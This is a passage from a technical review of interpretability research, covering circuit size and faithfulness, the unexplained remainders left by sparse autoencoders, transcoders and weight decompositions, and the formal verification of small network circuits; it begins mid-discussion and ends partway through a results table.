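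Arora and colleagues scored each circuit on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with all candidate units ablated. If a circuit is good, the model scores close to 1 when everything outside the circuit is ablated and close to 0 when only the circuit is ablated. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to perfect on both tests. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

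Circuits built from neurons were about the same size as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because the alternative circuits were built from MLP outputs, which already mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made these circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way to estimate each neuron's importance, closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given prompt, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by that neuron's estimated effect on the output.

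Neurons have an advantage for verification: they are part of the model, so using them leaves no remainder, unlike using a sparse autoencoder.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many edges between them. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. The neurons can also be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, for concepts such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

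Sparse autoencoder features do not always solve this problem. In a LessWrong post, David Udell traced feature circuits for five familiar phrases in GPT-2 small. The feature with the most direct influence matched the model's next token for only two of the five, and most of the features upstream of it had no clear meaning.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The January studies differ in almost every part of their method. The table also includes *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, a follow-up that Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues published in May 2026.

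| | Kervadec and colleagues, January | Arora and colleagues | Kervadec and colleagues, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Edges between token positions and layers | MLP neurons | Edges between token positions and layers |
| Target | Probabilities of all next tokens | Singular or plural verb | Probabilities of all next tokens |
| Ranking | Size of the vector | Estimated effect on the answer | Size relative to other edges into the same node |
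| Ablation | Zero | Mean (main tests) | Zero |
| Result | 30% of edges for the top token in one model | About 200 neurons for near-perfect scores | 0.1% of edges for the top token |

The difference in targets is enough to make the two January results compatible. A model could choose between "have" and "has" with 200 neurons while using much of the network to set the probabilities of thousands of other words. Arora and colleagues also left attention running, and mean ablation preserved what their sentences had in common, such as that a verb comes next. Their 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose the form of the verb, but not to produce the whole prediction.

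The measured size of a circuit also depends on the search method. A large vector may have little effect because later components respond little to its direction, while a small one may determine the answer. Any faithful subgraph that a search finds gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. The January density study acknowledged that a better search might give lower densities, and the May study confirmed that it does.

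In the May study, Kervadec and colleagues divided each edge's size by the total size of all edges entering the same node, then built each subgraph by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge available. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the error fell steeply as the subgraph grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges. About 0.1% was enough to recover the most likely token, roughly 300 times less than the 30% needed in January. The text fragments were twice as long, but that explains little of the change, since doubling the length only about quadruples the number of attention edges. The January subgraphs therefore looked dense mostly because of the search method.

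The full output distribution still depends on much more of the network. With 1% of the edges, the subgraphs reproduced only the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and reproducing more took about ten times as many edges. The first 1% were mostly in early layers, and the edges added after that were mainly attention edges in later layers. An analyst may therefore need to examine only a small part of the network to certify the model's most likely answer, but would need to examine much more of it to certify that an unlikely output stays unlikely.

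Even the core is large in absolute terms. For a 100-token prompt, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges, so a core with 0.1% of them has about 5,000. Kervadec and colleagues identified which edges were in the core but did not explain what those edges compute.

### One boundary for many inputs

A fixed boundary between the explained and unexplained parts is most useful if the model relies on the same components for different inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether models do this, using six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They took the top 10% of units for each prompt as its circuit, then measured what share of those units appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task.

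When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, the median was 89% with one method of scoring importance and 78% with another. When the units were neurons, it was about 4% with both methods. In the one model where circuits of sparse autoencoder features were tested, they were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons.

The circuits of heads and MLPs were stable partly because they were much the same for every task. With the first scoring method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that different kinds of task use different neurons in the same layers.

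A boundary around whole attention heads and MLPs can stay fixed for many inputs, but each MLP must fall entirely on one side, including those that nearly every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs, which are usually harder to explain than attention heads. A boundary around individual neurons can be much more selective, but it may have to change from prompt to prompt. If each prompt used a random 10% of neurons, 30 prompts would together use 96% of them. Real circuits overlap more than random ones, so the total would grow more slowly, but a boundary that covers every prompt could still contain much of the network.

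Some of the variation may come from the search instead of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs to a search produced different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two scoring methods also produced different circuits of heads and MLPs, which shared only 23% of their combined components.

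A theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows when two sets of edges with little overlap must both give the right answer. Suppose their estimated contributions to each logit never differ by more than δ on the task. Exchanging one set for the other can then change the gap between two logits by at most 2δ, so both sets give the right answer if it always leads by more than 2δ. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist and does not show how often they do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when models' confidence in their answers was low and less common when it was high.

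If two circuits are interchangeable, an analyst may need to explain only one of them to account for the behaviour. But the other still runs, so a certificate has to bound its influence. The backup name movers, for example, add little to the lead when the main name movers are working, but can supply almost all of it when those heads are removed. A bound based on their normal output would be far too low for an input on which they replace the main ones.

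Variation between inputs creates the same problem for the whole unexplained part. In the first section's example, the analyst could certify the decision only if the unexplained part added a vector shorter than 1.5. Suppose the vector's length never exceeds 0.5 on sentences that test verb agreement, but reaches 4 on sentences with rare names. A single limit covering both would have to be at least 4, so the analyst could certify neither. If the declared domain contained only agreement sentences, the analyst could certify the decision by proving a limit of 0.5.

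## Where in a language model does the unexplained computation sit?

Every tool for explaining language models leaves some of the computation unexplained. Researchers have begun to study whether the unexplained part is concentrated in particular layers, components, token positions or directions. The answer depends on the tool, because what counts as unexplained differs from one tool to another.

### The errors of sparse autoencoders

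A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error, ε(x), equals the original activation vector x:

x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + ε(x)

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation. The error is the remainder that this tool leaves unexplained.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns in this error in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest. They report that a linear function of x predicts over 90% of the variation in the error's squared length and about half of the error vector, though individual autoencoders ranged from 70% to 95% for the length and from 15% to 72% for the vector. The length was harder to predict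 in the first few and last few layers than in the middle ones.

If an autoencoder has missed a feature, the missing contribution is close to a linear function of x, so a regression on x can predict it. The predictable half of the error therefore probably includes features that a larger autoencoder would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable half stayed about the same size in larger autoencoders, provided the number of active features per token stayed fixed. For example, if a small autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance in x unexplained, half of it predictable, a larger one might leave 14%, with 4 points predictable and 10 unpredictable.

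Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. When the researchers ran the model with each kind of error in turn, both raised its loss roughly in proportion to their size. Choosing better activations for the existing features barely reduced the unpredictable part, while using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier in the model reduced it more.

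The errors are concentrated on particular tokens. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues accurately predicted a larger autoencoder's squared error on each token by multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on that token by a single constant. Larger autoencoders therefore mostly make smaller errors on the same tokens. The token's identity predicted the error much less well than the full activation did, so context matters too.

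An analyst could use this pattern to choose a declared domain that avoids contexts with large errors. But a regression that predicts 90% of the variation can still be badly wrong about a single token, so it cannot replace a proved limit on the error, like the one Ladner and Althoff obtained for GPT-2.

The direction of the error matters as well as its length. Gurnee, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harms a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Later researchers found no such gap when they replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. This suggests that the errors point in directions the model uses, so treating them as random would underestimate their effect.

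Researchers can also measure what the errors do by removing them. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features and included each autoencoder's error as an extra component. In a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, removing the errors in the residual stream did much more damage than removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs.

In preliminary follow-up experiments on the same task in Gemma 2 2B, removing the residual stream errors at the last token in all but the last two of the model's 26 layers reduced the circuit's faithfulness to 0.13. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model's performance. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most. Restoring a few dozen features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought faithfulness back to about 0.8. Much of the errors' influence on this task therefore seems to pass through features that later autoencoders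 capture, though some of it may take other paths.

### Error nodes and frozen attention

Circuit tracing, the method that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, assigns each error to a definite layer and token position. Each feature of their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. At layer 3, for example, the transcoder estimates the MLP's output y₃ as

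ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, and each D is a matrix that translates one layer's features into a contribution to layer 3. The difference y₃ − ŷ₃ is the error node for layer 3, and each token position has its own. Their 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 1,700 of these error vectors.

For each prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from the original model's run. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. They draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph.

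An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows which features an error influenced but not what caused the error.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

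Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error nodes, and those features get 75% of their own input from tokens and 25% from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the features have a combined weight of 0.8, so the average is (0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 78%. How much of the graph counts as explained therefore depends on which score is used. Both scores measure how much the errors contributed on one prompt, so they don't limit how much the errors could contribute on another.

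Frozen attention creates a gap that neither score measures. The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

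Researchers also have to prune the graphs before anyone can read them, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Because a transcoder may use a different mechanism from the MLP it imitates, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's own weights instead. They write each weight matrix W as

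W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It measures how strongly the input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. The delta component, Δ, is whatever these terms don't reproduce, so including it makes the equation exact.

A second network assigns each piece a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each token position. An ablation may multiply the piece by any number from g to 1, and this should not change the model's output. A piece therefore has to stay as it is if g is 1, and should be fully or partly removable if g is 0. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it. Training keeps the total importance low, which pushes the method to explain each prediction with as few pieces as possible.

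Bushnaq and colleagues require every permitted combination of ablations to preserve the output, because removing all the unimportant pieces together would be too weak a test. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5.

There are far too many combinations to try every one. Random sampling mostly finds typical combinations, not the most damaging ones, so the researchers also use gradient ascent to search for damaging combinations and train the pieces to withstand them. This approximates worst-case ablation. When they trained a decomposition without the search, they found ablations that made its predictions worse than random.

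They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits. This left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each token position. Of those 205, 92 were in the last layer.

The table shows the model's loss with different parts of the decomposition switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

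| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The leftover Δ is small. Its mean squared size is 0.0000024 per weight, and removing it raises the loss by only 0.01. But a small average does not rule out a large effect in the worst case. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns and an input vector whose coordinates are about 1, random leftover weights would add a vector of length about 1.2 to the output. If the same total error were concentrated in a single direction, it could add a vector of length about 33.

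Most of what the decomposition fails to explain is in the thousands of pieces it treats as unimportant. Leaving them all out raises the loss by 0.23, much more than leaving out Δ does. Removing a carefully chosen combination of them is far worse. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives 67.

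Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they don't think it should withstand every possible ablation. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Most of these contributions cancel, so their total is typically about 1 or −1. If an adversary removes only the negative ones, the total becomes about 50, which makes the pieces look essential even though the model wasn't really using them. In evaluation, the researchers limit this problem by making the adversary use the same ablation across a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise in a single input, but a proof that covers every combination of ablations doesn't have this protection.

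The decomposition also shows how much an ordinary circuit can leave out. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her" with all the others switched off, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the rest respond to the verb "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to keep alongside them, the probability fell below 0.0005.

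A search that allowed for an adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the computations that favour other words. The researchers did not try to explain all 150. For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence, in the same positions.

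### Interference weights

Superposition is another reason to expect unexplained computation throughout a network. When many features share a few dimensions, connecting two of them also creates connections that don't help the model. If these interference weights were pure noise, an analyst could delete them and interpret the rest.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this idea in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and kept the error as a separate term. They then calculated the direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between all the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. There are about 331 million of these, and they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

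For example, the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which would produce "ACETYLCHOLINutions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make predictions worse. The model still gets the word right because other connections outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss on average. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because removing it improves the predictions.

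Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so the weights did not divide neatly into a useful group and a useless one.

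A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was interference. One feature that responds to French word endings had its largest connections to Arabic-script tokens, and these were useless or harmful. But a feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected. Discarding small weights would therefore keep some interference and lose some useful computation.

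Even without the interference, the model would be hard to interpret. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million virtual weights (2.4% of them), and keeping 99% would take about 45 million (13.6%). The original model has only 2.9 million parameters. The estimates ignore any interactions between weights removed together. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would allow a much shorter description, but they have not found one.

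### Is attention readable and the MLP opaque?

Researchers, including Ladner and Althoff, often describe attention as readable and the MLP as opaque. An attention pattern is a table that anyone can inspect, whereas many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Circuit tracing leaves almost the opposite gap. It explains much of what the MLPs do in terms of features, but it takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Bushnaq and colleagues say that Kamath and colleagues extended circuit tracing to attention in 2025, but that the extended method does not identify computations spread across several heads.

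Computations shared between attention heads may be common. In the second attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model, every piece that helps determine where the heads attend has weights in more than one head. This is only weak evidence of shared computation, because some of those weights may do nothing. The researchers therefore traced several behaviours in detail, including attention to the previous token, and found that multiple heads contributed to them. Explaining each of these heads separately would miss how they work together.

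Attention also accounts for a large share of the decomposition's pieces in that layer, with 386 compared to 462 for the MLP. Most of the attention pieces determine what information moves between positions, and only 63 determine where it moves.

Attention can also look less important than it is if researchers test only a circuit with all the unimportant pieces switched off. Given "< u , v", the full model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at the last position reduces this to 0.015, but removing the same pieces from the circuit leaves the probability close to 1.

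Sometimes a feature in the MLP can't be understood without accounting for attention. Turner and colleagues found a feature that responds to new lines in blocks of code. Attention to nearby code activates the feature, while negative inputs from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to them. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which alone would suggest that it tracks position in the text, but the position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels the position information arriving directly.

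The common claim is therefore right about how attention patterns look, but that doesn't mean researchers can explain attention. None of these studies compares the unexplained shares of attention and MLPs on a common scale, so they don't show which is larger. The most detailed evidence about attention also comes from very small models, and larger ones may split computation differently between attention and MLPs. For now, an analyst can't assume that isolating the MLPs would isolate all the unexplained computation.

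### The remainder depends on the tool

The size and location of the unexplained computation depend on the tool as well as the model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in the 67-million-parameter model with transcoders, one for each layer. The best transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by only 0.18 when they were also tested on those activations. When each one instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5.

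Transcoders trained with those errors present had the opposite problem, raising the loss by as little as 0.32 in their training conditions but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean activations. They had partly learned to correct each other's mistakes instead of imitating the MLPs, so the error at one layer can depend on the transcoders at other layers even when the MLP has not changed. The weight decomposition was more consistent, raising the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested.

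The weight decomposition produces different pieces when it is repeated with a different random seed. When the researchers matched each piece's direction to the most similar one from another run, the average similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.13 before training, and ordinary transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, two analysts could draw different boundaries around the unexplained part of the same model without either making a mistake.

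A small remainder does not guarantee a good explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an analyst invents a separate component for every training example and chooses its weights to reproduce the model's output exactly. The remainder on those examples is zero, but the components form a lookup table that explains nothing about how the model works and would be useless on new inputs. To rule this out, a method has to restrict what counts as an explanation, and the remainder depends on which restriction it uses.

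Engels and colleagues found that tokens that are hard for a small autoencoder remain hard for a larger one, which suggests that those contexts really are harder to describe with a few features. But they compared only autoencoders of similar design at the same layer, so the same tokens might not be hard for a transcoder or a weight decomposition.

Although the remainder depends on the tool, an analyst can still prove something useful about it. Once the stand-in is fixed, the original model is exactly the stand-in plus its remainder, and a valid limit on that remainder holds even if the model could be divided in other ways. For circuit tracing, the limit would have to cover the error vectors at every layer and token position, as well as any changes in the attention patterns. For the weight decomposition, certifying a small circuit like the six pieces that predict "her" would require limiting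 both Δ and the combined effect of thousands of supposedly unimportant pieces.

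## Can an understood circuit be formally verified?

Researchers have formally verified circuits, but so far mainly in small vision networks and in language models modified to make the proof possible. A proof requires a precise claim, a declared domain and a network whose operations a verifier can handle. Ordinary language models usually don't meet the last requirement.

### How a verifier works

A neural network verifier tries to prove that no permitted input produces a forbidden output, or to find a counterexample, which is a permitted input that does. If it can do neither, it returns "unknown".

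Most verifiers use bound propagation, which works out layer by layer what values the neurons can take. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is their sum. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

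The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The proof fails because these separate bounds don't capture the fact that the two neurons can't be positive at the same time.

Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For these values of x, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and leaves 1, so the proof succeeds.

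Branching, which here means treating positive and negative x as separate cases, also works. In each case one neuron is 0 and the other is at most 1, so even the simple ranges are enough. In larger networks, verifiers usually compute linear bounds first and branch where those are too loose. They need to branch only on neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, but 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Ladner and Althoff note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually rely on approximate bounds.

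### What verifiers can handle now

Neural network verification tools compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second, solving 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

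A network's architecture can matter more than its size for verification. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change and others every pixel. But α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, even though these had just two or three layers and their designers had already replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. The designers had also removed most of the transformer problems with counterexamples, so this test could not expose false proofs.

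The competition's main language problems are much easier. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080, but the networks have only 128 hidden neurons and classify sentences that a separate, unverified language model has already turned into vectors.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof that another program can check.

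Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies queries by keys, then attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) adds that softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and layer normalisation both use operations that linear arithmetic can't represent exactly, so a verifier has to use approximate bounds. To measure how loose its bounds are, the paper searches for the smallest change that breaks each claim. The true limit lies between the largest change the verifier proves safe and the smallest change the search finds harmful.

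*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a better bound for softmax. If each of 100 attention scores can lie anywhere in its own range, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of highest and lowest scores. The paper proves that the worst case for a weighted sum of the attention weights is always one of these combinations, and that a verifier needs to check only about one combination per score. No method can get a tighter bound from the ranges alone, so a verifier would have to track how the scores depend on each other and on the values they multiply to improve on it. The paper tests the method on small image models.

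### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Most verification problems concern one network, but a claim that a circuit is faithful concerns two: the circuit and the full model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan define two such claims. Let f(z) be the model's output on input z, and let f_C(z | a) be the circuit's output on z when the components outside the circuit have the values a. The circuit is input-robust if

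‖f_C(z | a) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region

Here a stays fixed, usually at zero, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The region might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of a sample image. The circuit is patching-robust if

‖f_C(x | a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a that some input in the region can produce

Here x is a sample input, and the values outside the circuit vary. Patching robustness is closer to what an analyst needs to isolate an unexplained part, because it covers every value the part can take on inputs in the region, while zero and mean ablation each test only one set of values.

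To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and give both the same input. They treat the pair as a single network and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, they give the copy the sample input and the full model a varying one. In the copy, they set every component outside the circuit to the value the full model computes there.

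If a circuit is input-robust, a proof about it can also apply to the model. Each of the circuit's logits is within δ of the model's, so if the circuit scores one answer more than 2δ above every other, the model must also score that answer highest. The analyst doesn't need to understand the rest of the model, but the verifier still has to compute bounds for all of it, so the proof can require a lot of computation even if the circuit is small.

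Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four vision networks. Starting from the full network, they removed neurons or convolutional filters one at a time, provided the circuit stayed faithful. One version of this search tested faithfulness on sample inputs, and the other required a proof of input robustness. They found 100 circuits per network with each version.

| Task | Average size, sampling | Share that were robust | Average size, proof | Average time, proof |
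|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average, but more than half of its circuits were not robust on any of the four tasks. The proved circuits were all robust and only slightly larger. The pattern was similar for patching robustness, where only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, and the proved circuits were about the same size. The proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes on average.

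These results are a strong reason to distrust circuits tested only on samples, because many such circuits failed on inputs very close to those samples. The results don't show that the same method would work on a language model, because none of these networks uses attention.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Analysts usually want the smallest faithful circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components that read two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines the components' outputs with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

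- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ and v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network therefore always outputs x₂, and a circuit is faithful if it also always outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
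| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No other faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit looks as small as possible if we only try removing one component at a time. Removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough by itself. No set of components can be removed from the subset-minimal circuit without breaking it, but it is still twice the size of the smallest circuit.

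A search that tries to remove each component once can miss such combinations. Repeating the search until no single component can be removed guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size. When each check is a proof that takes minutes, the search quickly becomes slow.

One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test in the XOR example is not monotonic, because v₁ is faithful alone but not with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test that requires both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any combination of values that components can take separately must also be possible jointly. The second condition is demanding,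 because components that respond to the same input often vary together.

To find the smallest circuit of all, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the earlier example, where head A or head B could supply the right name, A and B form a blocking set. If the circuit also always needs another unit, M, then M is a blocking set by itself. The smallest faithful circuits are then M with A and M with B, because each contains at least one member of every blocking set.

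The search for blocking sets also gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In the experiments, some circuits from the single-pass search were that size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists. But even the smallest circuit may leave out a working backup, such as head B.

### Four properties of a language model circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified circuits for two text tasks. In the quote task, the circuit has to close a quotation with the mark, single or double, that matches the opening one. In the bracket task, it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. In both, the circuit's decision is whichever of the two tokens has the higher logit.

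Somani verifies four properties on a declared domain of prompts:

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt, the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program.
- **Invariance:** the decision stays the same when only irrelevant content in the prompt changes.
- **Edge necessity:** for every edge in the circuit, there is at least one prompt where setting that edge to zero changes the decision.
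- **Robustness:** the decision stays the same if every coordinate of the circuit's final residual stream changes by up to ε.

The certified radius is the largest change per coordinate that can't reverse the decision. If m is the gap between the two logits and d is the difference between the two tokens' readout vectors, the radius is

ρ = m / ‖d‖₁

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's coordinates. For example, if m is 0.9 and the coordinates of d are 1, −2 and 3, the radius is 0.9/6 = 0.15. The worst change moves each coordinate by 0.15 in the most harmful direction and reduces the gap to zero. This is the same kind of calculation as the worked margin in the first section, but it limits each coordinate instead of the length of the whole vector.

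Somani first verified all four properties for both tasks in a model with about 8,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 128 possible inputs per task. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six.

However, the proof of robustness depended on the training run. The small model used a simplified form of normalisation made of linear pieces, and the verifier could handle only changes that stayed within one piece. When Somani retrained the model, half the inputs for each task were too close to a boundary between pieces. The verifier returned "unknown" even for ε = 0.001, although no change reversed a decision. A model without normalisation had no such boundaries, and the proof succeeded.

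### Exact circuits were hard to find in a larger model

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads. The model used sparsemax in place of softmax and LeakyReLU in place of the usual MLP nonlinearity, because both are piecewise linear. Somani then gradually replaced all 25 layer normalisations with fixed scaling over 5,000 further training steps. The final loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way, and almost all of the increase came from sparsemax.

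Somani next searched this model for circuits that gave the correct answer on every prompt. In each round, Somani tested the chosen circuits on new prompts, then added those prompts to the set used for the next search.

| Round | Prompts used in search | New prompts | Quote circuit, correct | Bracket circuit, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
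| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

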